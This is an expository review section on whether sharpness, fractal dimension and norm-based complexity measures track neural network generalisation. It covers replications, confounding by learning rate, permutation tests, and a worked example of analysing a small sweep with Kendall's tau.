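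Andriushchenko and colleagues studied 50 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed. The copies had very similar errors on MNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The taus between worst-case adaptive sharpness and MNLI error were between −0.11 and 0.05, as expected from such a narrow spread. The same models were also tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues. On one part of HANS, the errors ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, but the taus were between −0.24 and −0.09. The narrow spread of errors on MNLI therefore does not explain the lack of a positive correlation.

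### A fractal dimension that worked on two datasets and failed on a third

The best-documented disagreement between datasets concerns the dimension of the path that a network's weights take during training, which Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Simsekli (2023) proposed as a complexity measure in *Generalization Bounds using Data-Dependent Fractal Dimensions*. They trained a network to convergence with plain stochastic gradient descent, continued for 5,000 more steps, and saved the weights at every step, which gave a set of 5,000 points. A set has dimension d if covering it with balls of radius δ takes about 1/δᵈ balls when δ is small. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a jagged path can have a higher dimension that need not be a whole number.

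Counting balls is impractical in a space with thousands of axes, so the calculation uses a result from topology. The shortest tree joining n points sampled from the cloud has a total length that grows roughly as n to the power 1 − 1/d, where d is the cloud's dimension. If the logarithm of the length plotted against the logarithm of n has slope m, the dimension is 1/(1 − m). A slope of 0.5 means a dimension of 2, and a slope of 0.8 means 5.

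The result depends on how one measures distance. Earlier work used the Euclidean distance between weight vectors. Dupuis and colleagues replaced it with a loss-based distance, the average absolute difference between the losses of two networks on each training example. They proved that, with high probability, the largest generalisation gap along the path is at most roughly

B √[(d + I + log(1/η)) / n]

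where B is the largest possible loss, n is now the number of training examples, η is the probability that the bound fails, and I measures how strongly the path depends on the particular training data. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one does not require a limit on how fast the loss can change with the weights. If I does not vary too much between networks, a higher dimension should go with a larger gap.

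They tested the prediction on a grid of six learning rates and six batch sizes. The data were California house prices, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same grid and the same code for computing the dimension. The table gives tau with the generalisation gap, which is a gap in loss for the house prices and in accuracy for the images:

| Network and data | Euclidean, 2023 | Euclidean, repeat | Loss-based, 2023 | Loss-based, repeat |
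|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, housing | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Seven layers, housing | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Five layers, MNIST | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Seven layers, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.14 |

(The 0.77 for the seven-layer network may be a copying error, because the original table gives the identical figure and standard deviation for Spearman's rho, which is usually higher than tau.)

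Apart from that figure, the repeat agrees closely with the original except for the loss-based dimension on CIFAR-10, where the repeat gives a tau of −0.14 from 36 networks (p ≈ 0.23). Chance does not explain the difference from the other datasets, because even the lowest of the other loss-based taus in the repeat, 0.54, differs from −0.14 with a p-value below 0.0001 if each comes from 36 independent runs. Different hyperparameter ranges do not explain it either, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 grids were the same.

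Tan and colleagues traced the low tau to several networks with high learning rates, which had a very high loss-based dimension and a small gap. They could not explain why these networks appeared in their experiment but not in the original. All of these networks had reached 100 per cent training accuracy, as the procedure required.

One of their checks suggests that the loss-based dimension is less reliable for AlexNet than for the other networks. They continued training for 15,000 steps after convergence, calculated the dimension separately for each block of 5,000 steps, and compared how the blocks ranked the networks. For AlexNet, the taus between the loss-based rankings were 0.46 for the first and second blocks, 0.16 for the second and third, and 0.11 for the first and third. The taus between the Euclidean rankings were 0.68 to 0.78. The individual taus are uncertain because the check used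 ten seeds of each model. An unstable measure would tend to have a correlation near zero with the generalisation gap, but random instability alone does not explain why the failures were concentrated at high learning rates.

It is also unclear whether the dataset matters here, because the type of network changed too. The housing and MNIST networks were fully connected, while CIFAR-10 used the convolutional AlexNet. A second experiment also suggests that the architecture matters. Tan and colleagues produced networks that generalise badly by training them first on random labels and then on the correct ones. On CIFAR-10, both dimensions were higher for the badly generalising AlexNets, as they should be, but lower for badly generalising versions of another convolutional network. They were also lower for the five-layer network on MNIST.

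Other quantities also changed sign between datasets. The norm of the final weights had taus of 0.72 and 0.81 with the generalisation gap on housing, but −0.81 and −0.88 on MNIST and −0.91 on CIFAR-10. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is set before training, had taus between −0.84 and −0.91 on the image datasets but only 0.10 and 0.21 on housing. On the image datasets, this ratio correlated more strongly with the gap than either dimension did, so the learning rate is an obvious candidate for a common cause of both the dimensions and the gap.

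### What remained after allowing for the learning rate

To test that possibility, Tan and colleagues took one batch size at a time and calculated the partial tau between dimension and gap, given the learning rate. Two depths and six batch sizes make twelve results for each dataset and type of dimension:

| Data | Dimension | Positive, p < 0.05 | Negative, p < 0.05 | p of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
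| Housing | Euclidean | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Housing | Loss-based | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| MNIST | Euclidean | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| MNIST | Loss-based | 9 | 0 | 3 |

On the housing dataset, the loss-based dimension had an overall tau of 0.54 or 0.64, but most of its partial taus were negative, down to −0.66. Tan and colleagues suggest that the loss-based dimension may be the better measure because the learning rate explained its correlation in fewer cases. But on housing, most of the correlations that the learning rate did not explain were negative, while the theory predicts a positive association.

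This difference between the datasets is real. For the seven-layer network, the partial tau at the second-largest batch size was −0.51 on housing and 0.31 on MNIST. Each figure comes from 60 runs, which puts the two more than seven standard deviations apart. Even if the 60 runs carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.002.

The other test, which uses conditional mutual information and shuffles runs within each configuration, gave 20 of 24 p-values below 0.05 on housing and 4 of 24 on MNIST. Mutual information does not show whether a relationship is positive or negative, and the partial taus on housing were mostly negative, so the housing results do not support the theory either. On MNIST, the positive partial taus may come from an effect of the learning rate that the regression missed but shuffling within configurations removes.

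The p-values of both tests come from 60 runs, with ten seeds at each of six learning rates. The published p-values match the normal approximation for 60 independent runs, which gives 0.14 for a tau of 0.13 and 0.09 for a tau of 0.15. If the regression misses part of the learning rate's effect, the ten runs at each learning rate share what remains, so they are not independent and the p-values of the partial taus are too small.

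A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the null hypothesis is true, although Tan and colleagues write that it "implies the acceptance of the null hypothesis of conditional independence". A test based on the average tau within six groups of ten runs would miss a true average of 0.2 about half the time, and a test based on mutual information probably has less power, because it must estimate probabilities from only ten runs per group. They similarly take a p-value above 0.05 for a partial correlation as a sign that the learning rate has a significant influence, but they would need to show that the correlation dropped when they controlled for the learning rate.

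Their results also include a partial correlation that is significant at one batch size and not at another. For the five-layer network on MNIST, the loss-based dimension had a partial tau of 0.26 (p < 0.005) at a batch size of 121 and 0.12 (p = 0.18) at 166, the next size up. The difference between the two taus has a p-value of about 0.24, so there is little reason to think that the learning rate explains the correlation at one batch size and not at the other.

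Neither test covers CIFAR-10, the dataset on which the loss-based dimension failed, so the role of the learning rate is least clear there.

A set of 5,000 points is finite and strictly has dimension zero, so the bounds never applied directly to the computed quantity. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the dimension with two quantities that can be calculated on a finite path, and proved bounds for both. One is the sum of the edge lengths of the shortest tree connecting the points, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. The other, positive magnitude, is a variant of magnitude, which measures the effective number of distinct points. On vision transformers and networks for graph data, both had higher granulated Kendall coefficients than the dimensions. The granulated coefficient does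 not remove the effect of the hyperparameter that varies, so this comparison does not show whether the new quantities depend less on the learning rate.

### Sharpness with positive and negative correlations

Sharpness shows the same pattern across more datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured it for several collections of networks. The table gives the range of taus with test error over the versions of sharpness and perturbation radii that they tried. The last column refers to adaptive sharpness calculated after dividing the outputs by their spread:

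| Networks | Number | Standard | Adaptive | Adaptive, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | – | −0.55 to 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.46 |
| CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | – | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.04 |
| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI | 50 | – | −0.34 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.05 |
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | 0.14 to 0.30 | −0.53 to 0.26 | −0.52 to 0.30 |
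| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | −0.61 to −0.04 | −0.68 to −0.07 | −0.44 to −0.11 |

(They trained 200 networks of each type on CIFAR-10 before applying their cut-off for training error.)

The choice of sharpness measure mattered as much as the choice of dataset. For the 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, average-case adaptive sharpness at the smallest radius had a tau of 0.46 with normalised outputs and −0.55 without, and both are significant. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average-case standard sharpness had a tau of 0.28 at two of its four radii, while average-case adaptive sharpness had a tau of −0.50 at a radius of 0.1. Both would be significant with as few as 30 independent networks. The test errors of the 56 ImageNet networks ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, so a narrow range of errors does not explain the weak results on ImageNet.

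The negative tau for adaptive sharpness is surprising because Kwon and colleagues had found a strongly positive one on CIFAR-10. The two studies varied different hyperparameters, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Both varied the learning rate, but only Andriushchenko and colleagues varied data augmentation, the strength of a penalty on sharpness during training, and mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, sharpness had a strong positive correlation with test error. This correlation did not hold across groups with different settings, so the pooled taus were weak or negative.

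A correlation can disappear when a study adds networks trained differently, as in this invented example. Ten networks trained without augmentation and ten trained with it make 45 pairs within each group and 100 pairs between the groups. Suppose the sharper network has the higher test error in all 90 pairs within the groups, but augmentation raises sharpness and lowers test error enough that all 100 pairs between the groups are discordant. Tau is then 1 in a study of either group alone, but (90 − 100)/190 = −0.05 in a study of all 20 networks.

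Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mostly followed the learning rate, with flatter networks at higher rates. High learning rates often improve generalisation when training from scratch. When fine-tuning CLIP, however, they destroy useful features that the model had already learned, and the networks do worse on images that differ from the training data. On three such test sets, the flattest CLIP models tended to have the highest error. The correlation between sharpness and generalisation would then differ between these settings because the learning rate affects generalisation differently in each.

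They also analysed diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to show how the data can determine which kind of sharpness is useful. In these networks, each coefficient of a linear prediction is the product of two weights. With suitably scaled perturbations and simplified inputs, average-case sharpness at a perfect fit equals the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Suppose one solution has coefficients 3, 0 and 0, and another has 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Average-case sharpness is 3 for the first and 4.5 for the second, so the first is flatter by that measure. Worst-case sharpness is 3 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the second is flatter by that one. If only a few inputs matter in the true relation, the first kind of solution usually generalises better and average-case sharpness ranks the two correctly. If every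 input matters a little, worst-case sharpness ranks them correctly. Across 200 such networks trained on data where 90 per cent of the true coefficients were zero, average-case sharpness had a tau of about 0.8 with the test loss.

### When the training procedure changes with the dataset

A study of medical images shows how easily other changes can look like an effect of the dataset. Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, computed 25 measures for networks that classify breast tumours on ultrasound images as benign or malignant. Each experiment had seven depths with 20 runs each. The first used 3,574 images combined from four sources, and the second used only the 562 images of one of those sources. The results for two of the measures are:

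| Experiment | Target | Magnitude-aware flatness | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,574 images | Gap | 0.491 | −0.280 |
| 562 images | Gap | −0.372 | 0.331 |
| 562 images | Test error | 0.381 | −0.485 |

The experiments in the first two rows differed in more than their images, so the change of sign between them does not show that flatness tracks generalisation on one set of images and not on the other. In the first, Vakanski and Xian trained every network to 1 per cent training error without regularisation. In the second, they stopped training when the validation error no longer fell, and they added dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. The shallowest networks in the second experiment underfitted, so they had a high error on both the training and the test images and a small gap between the two. The deeper networks had a larger gap but a lower test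 error. With test error as the target instead of the gap, both taus had the same signs as in the first experiment.

Vakanski and Xian conclude that magnitude-aware flatness correlated most consistently with generalisation. This holds if one uses the generalisation gap for the first experiment and test error for the others. They added test error after the gap gave results that contradicted the literature. Most of the comparisons are also between networks of different depths. A tau of 0.11 would be significant with 140 independent runs, but a comparison across seven depths has at most seven independent observations and would need a tau of 0.71.

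The measured error is also noisier in one experiment than in the other. For a network with a true error of 20 per cent, the error measured on a fifth of 562 images (112 images) would have a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. On a fifth of 3,574 images, it would be 1.5 points.

### Sharpness and complexity taken together

If sharpness fails on some collections because it leaves out a second factor, adding that factor should make the results agree better. Cheng and colleagues tested this in 2026 with sixteen combinations of a sharpness measure and a norm. For each setting, they trained at least 48 networks and kept at least 24 with a low training loss. They then measured the share of comparable pairs of networks that were ordered wrongly, which would be 50 per cent by chance.

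The most reliable norm was the function norm, which measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images. The most reliable sharpness measures used large perturbations, with a typical size of half of each weight. The table compares them with a more traditional pair, the trace of the Hessian, which describes tiny perturbations, and the norm of the weights:

| Data and network | Trace and weight norm | Large-perturbation trace and function norm |
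|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 | 13.4% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 without batch normalisation | 49.5% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13 without batch normalisation | 61.0% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 39.8% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet without batch normalisation | 51.0% | 31.3% |

The traditional pair works for ResNet-18 with batch normalisation but fails without it on the same dataset. With the other pair, this difference disappears, mostly because the perturbations are larger. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, changing only the size of the perturbation reduced the share of wrong pairs from 49.5 to 3.4 per cent. Small differences in the right-hand column mean little, since 24 networks form at most 276 pairs and 1.5 per cent of these is about four pairs.

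The better pair of measures also worked when Cheng and colleagues pooled networks from different datasets and architectures. It got 2.7 or 3.0 per cent of network pairs wrong, compared with 30.7 and 9.2 per cent for the weight norm with the same sharpness measure. The pooled figures include comparisons between datasets, which can be easier than comparisons within one.

All sixteen pairs still failed on WideResNet without batch normalisation, where the best one ordered 27.7 per cent of network pairs wrongly. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements or a third factor would explain the failure. Because they tested many pairs on the same networks, the best pair also needs to be confirmed on new settings.

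### A model in which the sign depends on the task

In one theoretical model, a real difference between datasets reverses the correlation. Annesi, Straziota and Malatesta (2026), in *A Flatness-Generalization Relation in the Teacher-Student Tree-Committee Machine*, studied a two-layer network whose hidden units each see a separate part of the input. A "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" with the same architecture learns from these examples. In the limit of very large networks, one can calculate the student's test error and the full distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Simulations with 2,000 weights agreed well with the calculations.

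The model avoids two common complications. The student has no layers that one can rescale without changing the outputs, so flatness does not depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The same calculation also covers two tasks: regression, in which the student predicts the teacher's output, and classification, in which the teacher gives only its sign. Annesi and colleagues varied the number of examples per weight, α, and checked whether flatter solutions had a lower test error. They used three measures of flatness, based on the mean, the upper edge and the lower edge of the eigenvalue distribution:

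| Task and amount of data | Mean eigenvalue | Upper edge | Lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, α below 1 | positive | positive | positive |
| Regression, α above 1 | positive | positive | negative |
| Classification, little data | positive | positive | positive |
| Classification, intermediate amount | about zero | about zero | about zero |
| Classification, plenty of data | can be negative | can be negative | can be negative |

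(The intermediate case arises only when the weight decay is weak enough.)

Two researchers who measured the same kind of sharpness in the same architecture could therefore find correlations with opposite signs because one used a classification task with little data and the other used one with plenty. Neither result would be due to chance, and more runs would make the disagreement clearer. This is the only explanation in the table near the start of this section that matching the experiments would not remove.

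Annesi and colleagues note that they compared solutions for different amounts of training data, whereas most experiments compare several networks trained on the same data. The correlation could have a different sign among networks trained on one dataset, and they leave that calculation to future work. They also used squared error for classification to make the calculation tractable, although most classifiers use cross-entropy. Their model shows that the sign can change, but not that such a change explains the negative taus for CLIP or for the vision transformers on CIFAR-10.

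## What does a sound analysis look like when only a dozen configurations can be trained?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adaptive sharpness rises with the generalisation gap of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The budget covers 12 configurations (four learning rates by three batch sizes), each trained with three seeds. The numbers in this example are invented.

### Decisions before the first run

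The researcher writes down the analysis before training anything. It compares average-case adaptive sharpness, measured at one radius, with the gap between training and test error. Every run stops at a training cross-entropy of 0.01, and a configuration counts only if all three of its seeds reach that value. The researcher averages sharpness and the gap over the seeds, then computes tau separately among the four configurations at each batch size, because batch size probably affects both quantities. The test statistic is the average of the three taus. The p-value comes from a two-sided restricted permutation test that shuffles the averaged gaps within each batch size.

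This plan would still be valid if a configuration were lost, because the groups need not be equal in size. If one configuration never reached the target loss, the three left at its batch size would have 6 possible orders instead of 24, and the test would have less power.

### Counting the orders within batch sizes

All 36 runs reach the target loss. Each entry below is an average over three seeds. For example, the gaps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 32 were 5.6, 6.1 and 5.7 per cent, which average 5.8.

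| Learning rate | Sharpness, batch 32 | Gap, batch 32 | Sharpness, batch 128 | Gap, batch 128 | Sharpness, batch 512 | Gap, batch 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.03 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 9.5 |

Each batch size has six pairs of configurations, so there are 18 in all. At a batch size of 32, the flattest configuration has a larger gap than the next two, which makes two discordant pairs. At 128, the sharpest configuration has a smaller gap than the second sharpest, which makes one. At 512, every pair is concordant. The taus are 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00, and their average is (15 − 3)/18 = 0.67.

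If the gaps had no association with sharpness, each batch size would have 24 equally likely orders, and the three together 24³ = 13,824. Four configurations have 1, 3, 5 and 6 orders with 0, 1, 2 and 3 discordant pairs. The researcher only has to count the ways of dividing up to three discordant pairs among the batch sizes:

| Total discordant pairs | How they can fall | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|
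| 0 | none anywhere | 1 |
| 1 | one in a single batch size: 3 × 3 | 9 |
| 2 | two in one: 3 × 5; one in each of two: 3 × 3 × 3 | 42 |
| 3 | three in one: 3 × 6; two in one and one in another: 6 × 5 × 3; one in each: 3 × 3 × 3 | 135 |

That makes 187 orders, and as many again are equally extreme in the other direction, so the p-value is 374/13,824 = 0.027.

A fourth discordant pair would add 333 orders to the count and raise the p-value to 0.075. Chance could easily have produced one by reversing the gaps of 7.7 and 7.9 per cent at a batch size of 512. If the gaps from single runs of one configuration have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, averages over three seeds have a standard deviation of 0.17 points. Two configurations whose true gaps differ by 0.2 points would then come out in the wrong order about one time in five. Chance could also have lowered the p-value, which would have been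 0.008 if the gaps of 8.6 and 8.3 per cent at a batch size of 128 had come out in the opposite order.

Hydrologists have long used this test, which they call the seasonal Kendall test. Hirsch, Slack and Smith (1981), in *Techniques of Trend Analysis for Monthly Water-Quality Data*, looked for trends in river pollution by comparing each month only with the same month in other years. They added up concordant minus discordant pairs over the months, as the researcher does over batch sizes, and gave a normal approximation for the sum. Here the sum is 12 and its variance is 3 × (4 × 3 × 13)/18 = 26. With the continuity correction, the p-value is 0.031, close to the exact 0.027. Without the correction it would be 0.019.

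Hirsch and colleagues warn that opposite trends in different months can cancel, and opposite taus at different batch sizes would do the same. The R function *kendallSeasonalTrendTest*, in the EnvStats package, includes a check for such disagreement. For taus of 0.33, 0.67 and 1.00, it gives a p-value of about 0.63, so there is no sign that tau differs between batch sizes. The check is weak with so few configurations, and even taus of 0.67, 0.67 and −0.67 would give about 0.085.

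The average tau also needs an interval. The Fisher formula does not work for groups of four, because it divides by n − 4. Kendall showed that the variance of tau from n independent observations is at most 2(1 − tau²)/n, which is 0.28 for four configurations and a tau of 0.67. The average of three such taus then has a standard deviation of at most about 0.30. This gives a rough 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 1, so sharpness might correctly order anywhere from just over half of the pairs to all of them.

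### What the result supports

The p-value is evidence that, among configurations with the same batch size, sharper networks tend to have larger gaps. Ignoring batch size would have given a more impressive result, with a tau of 0.79 over all 66 pairs and an exact p-value of 0.0001. That is mainly because 44 of the 48 pairs with different batch sizes are concordant, which batch size could cause by itself.

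Learning rate has the same problem within a batch size, where it is the only hyperparameter that varies and sharpness falls every time it rises. Ranking the configurations by learning rate alone, from highest to lowest, would give the same 15 concordant pairs and the same p-value of 0.027, and training more seeds would not separate sharpness from learning rate.

Shuffling within learning rates instead gives four groups of three configurations, with one discordant pair out of 12 and a p-value of 18/1,296 = 0.014. But only the batch size varies within each group, and it orders the configurations exactly as sharpness does. Each test therefore rules out one hyperparameter as the explanation but not the other.

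The 36 runs would have given a more sensitive test if they had covered twelve learning rates at each batch size, with one seed each. There would then be 198 pairs within batch sizes, and an average tau of about 0.26 would be significant, whereas with four learning rates it has to reach 0.67. Extra learning rates are more useful than extra seeds unless seed noise is large compared with the differences between neighbouring rates. They would not separate sharpness from the learning rate either.

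### Changing the training and pairing the runs

To rule out the learning rate as an explanation, the researcher can hold it fixed and change something else that alters sharpness. Each altered run is paired with an unaltered one that has the same hyperparameters, starting weights and data order, and the analysis uses the differences within pairs.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used this design for ResNet-18, VGG-19 and a vision transformer. They compared an unregularised baseline with weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), alone and in some combinations. SAM was designed to find flat minima, and computes each training step's gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. The radius ρ sets the distance to that point. Each treatment had ten seeds, matched to the ten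 baseline runs.

The study tested each treatment with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the differences in the predicted direction. If the treatment has no effect, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of signs are equally likely, so the p-value when all ten seeds agree with the prediction is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The study applied a false-discovery correction across the three sharpness measures for each treatment. This mattered little where all ten seeds agreed, since a p-value of 1/1,024 would survive even a Bonferroni correction for 51 tests at the 0.05 level.

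Ten seeds are a reasonable number for this design, and three are too few:

- *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares training methods on three matched seeds. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 0.25, however large the differences.
- With five seeds it is 0.0625, and *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) therefore makes no claim of significance for its five-seed comparisons.
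- *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks* (2026) has seven seeds and a set of 24 comparisons. Seven seeds allow a p-value of 0.016 at best, so no single comparison could pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.002.

Pairing also assumes more than equal averages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which uses a similar test on language models, requires that the two runs of a pair be exchangeable, or that the differences between paired runs be independent and symmetric around zero.

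### When sharper networks generalised better

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured sharpness in three ways, including the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness, which multiplies curvature by the size of the weights in the last layer. Despite its name, a higher relative flatness means a sharper network. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, were:

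| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0 | 28.1 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 27.9 | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 20.6 | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 19.8 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 10.4 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 6.9 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

Both measures rank the six kinds of training in exactly the opposite order to the gap, so tau is −1. Among the baseline networks alone, tau between relative flatness and the gap is 1. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained baselines at two batch sizes and two learning rates, and the gaps, from 15.0 to 28.1 points, have the same order as the relative flatness values, from 9 to 35. Four configurations are too few for this result to be significant. For the same architecture and dataset, tau can therefore be −1 or 1, depending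 on whether the researcher varies the regularisation or the learning rate and batch size.

The matched pairs also show changes in sharpness with little or no effect on the gap. Weight decay made the networks in the table significantly sharper on all three measures, but reduced the gap by only 0.1 points, which was not significant. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, SAM raised the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.22 to 1.58, and the gap grew slightly, from 39.0 to 39.9 points. In a smaller experiment, networks trained to separate two rings of points were sharper when the rings were closer together, but every network classified all the test points correctly.

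It also matters here whether the target is the generalisation gap or test accuracy. At the largest SAM radius, 0.5, the Fisher–Rao norm reached 14.8 and the gap shrank to 1.6 points, the smallest of any radius. But test accuracy was only 62.9 per cent, below the baseline, because the networks had barely fitted the training data. A radius of 0.25 gave the best test accuracy, 83.5 per cent.

Training loss is a likely common cause of some of these differences. Every network trained for 100 epochs rather than to a common loss. The networks with augmentation reached about 98 or 99 per cent training accuracy, and the other four groups in the table reached 100. Sharpness and the Fisher–Rao norm both fall as the training loss approaches zero, so a less complete fit would make the augmented networks look sharper. The comparison of SAM with the baseline is less affected by this problem because both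 fitted all the training images, although their losses may still have differed.

The one-sided tests hide some results that favour flatness. They tested the prediction that regularisation would make networks sharper, so they could not detect a significant decrease in sharpness. At the smallest radius, 0.0025, SAM lowered the average of all three sharpness measures and reduced the gap from 28.1 to 26.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, SAM lowered the Fisher–Rao norm of ResNet-18 from 0.48 to 0.43 and the gap from 49.6 to 46.3 points. The published tables mark these changes in sharpness only as non-significant. A two-sided test on ten seeds would have lost little power, since its smallest possible p-value is 0.002.

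Whether SAM flattens networks also depends on the measure. Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, using 18 radii for each combination of architecture, learning rate and batch size. The correlation between radius and the largest Hessian eigenvalue was negative in all 50 combinations and significant in 49. Deng and Pang attributed the exception to one anomalous eigenvalue estimate but kept it in their table. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues, however, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.023 at the smallest radius to 14.8 at the largest.

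Matched pairs show how SAM or augmentation changes sharpness and the generalisation gap, but not whether the change in sharpness caused the change in the gap. Augmentation, for example, gives the network more varied images, which could improve generalisation whatever happens to the curvature. Mason-Williams and colleagues therefore leave the causal relationship open. Their results do count against the claim that flatter networks always generalise better, because a single reliable counterexample would refute it.

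### What to report

Conference checklists ask researchers to report their seeds and hyperparameters. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that this does not settle how many runs are enough or how to draw a conclusion from a few. For a study of a complexity measure, a reader also needs:

- the number of configurations, the number of seeds for each, and the hyperparameters that varied
- tau with its interval, and the number of discordant pairs
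- the test, including which values it shuffled within which groups, and whether it was one-sided or two-sided
- every measure, radius, layer and target that the researcher tried
- the rule for excluding runs, when the researcher set it, and how many runs it removed

For the invented study, the results could read:

> We trained 12 configurations (four learning rates by three batch sizes) with three seeds each and excluded none. Adaptive sharpness and the generalisation gap had an average Kendall's tau of 0.67 within batch sizes, with 3 of 18 pairs discordant (approximate 95% interval 0.07 to 1; exact two-sided permutation test within batch sizes, p = 0.027). We chose the measure and its radius in advance and tried no others. Only the learning rate varied within each batch size, so we cannot separate its effect from that of sharpness.
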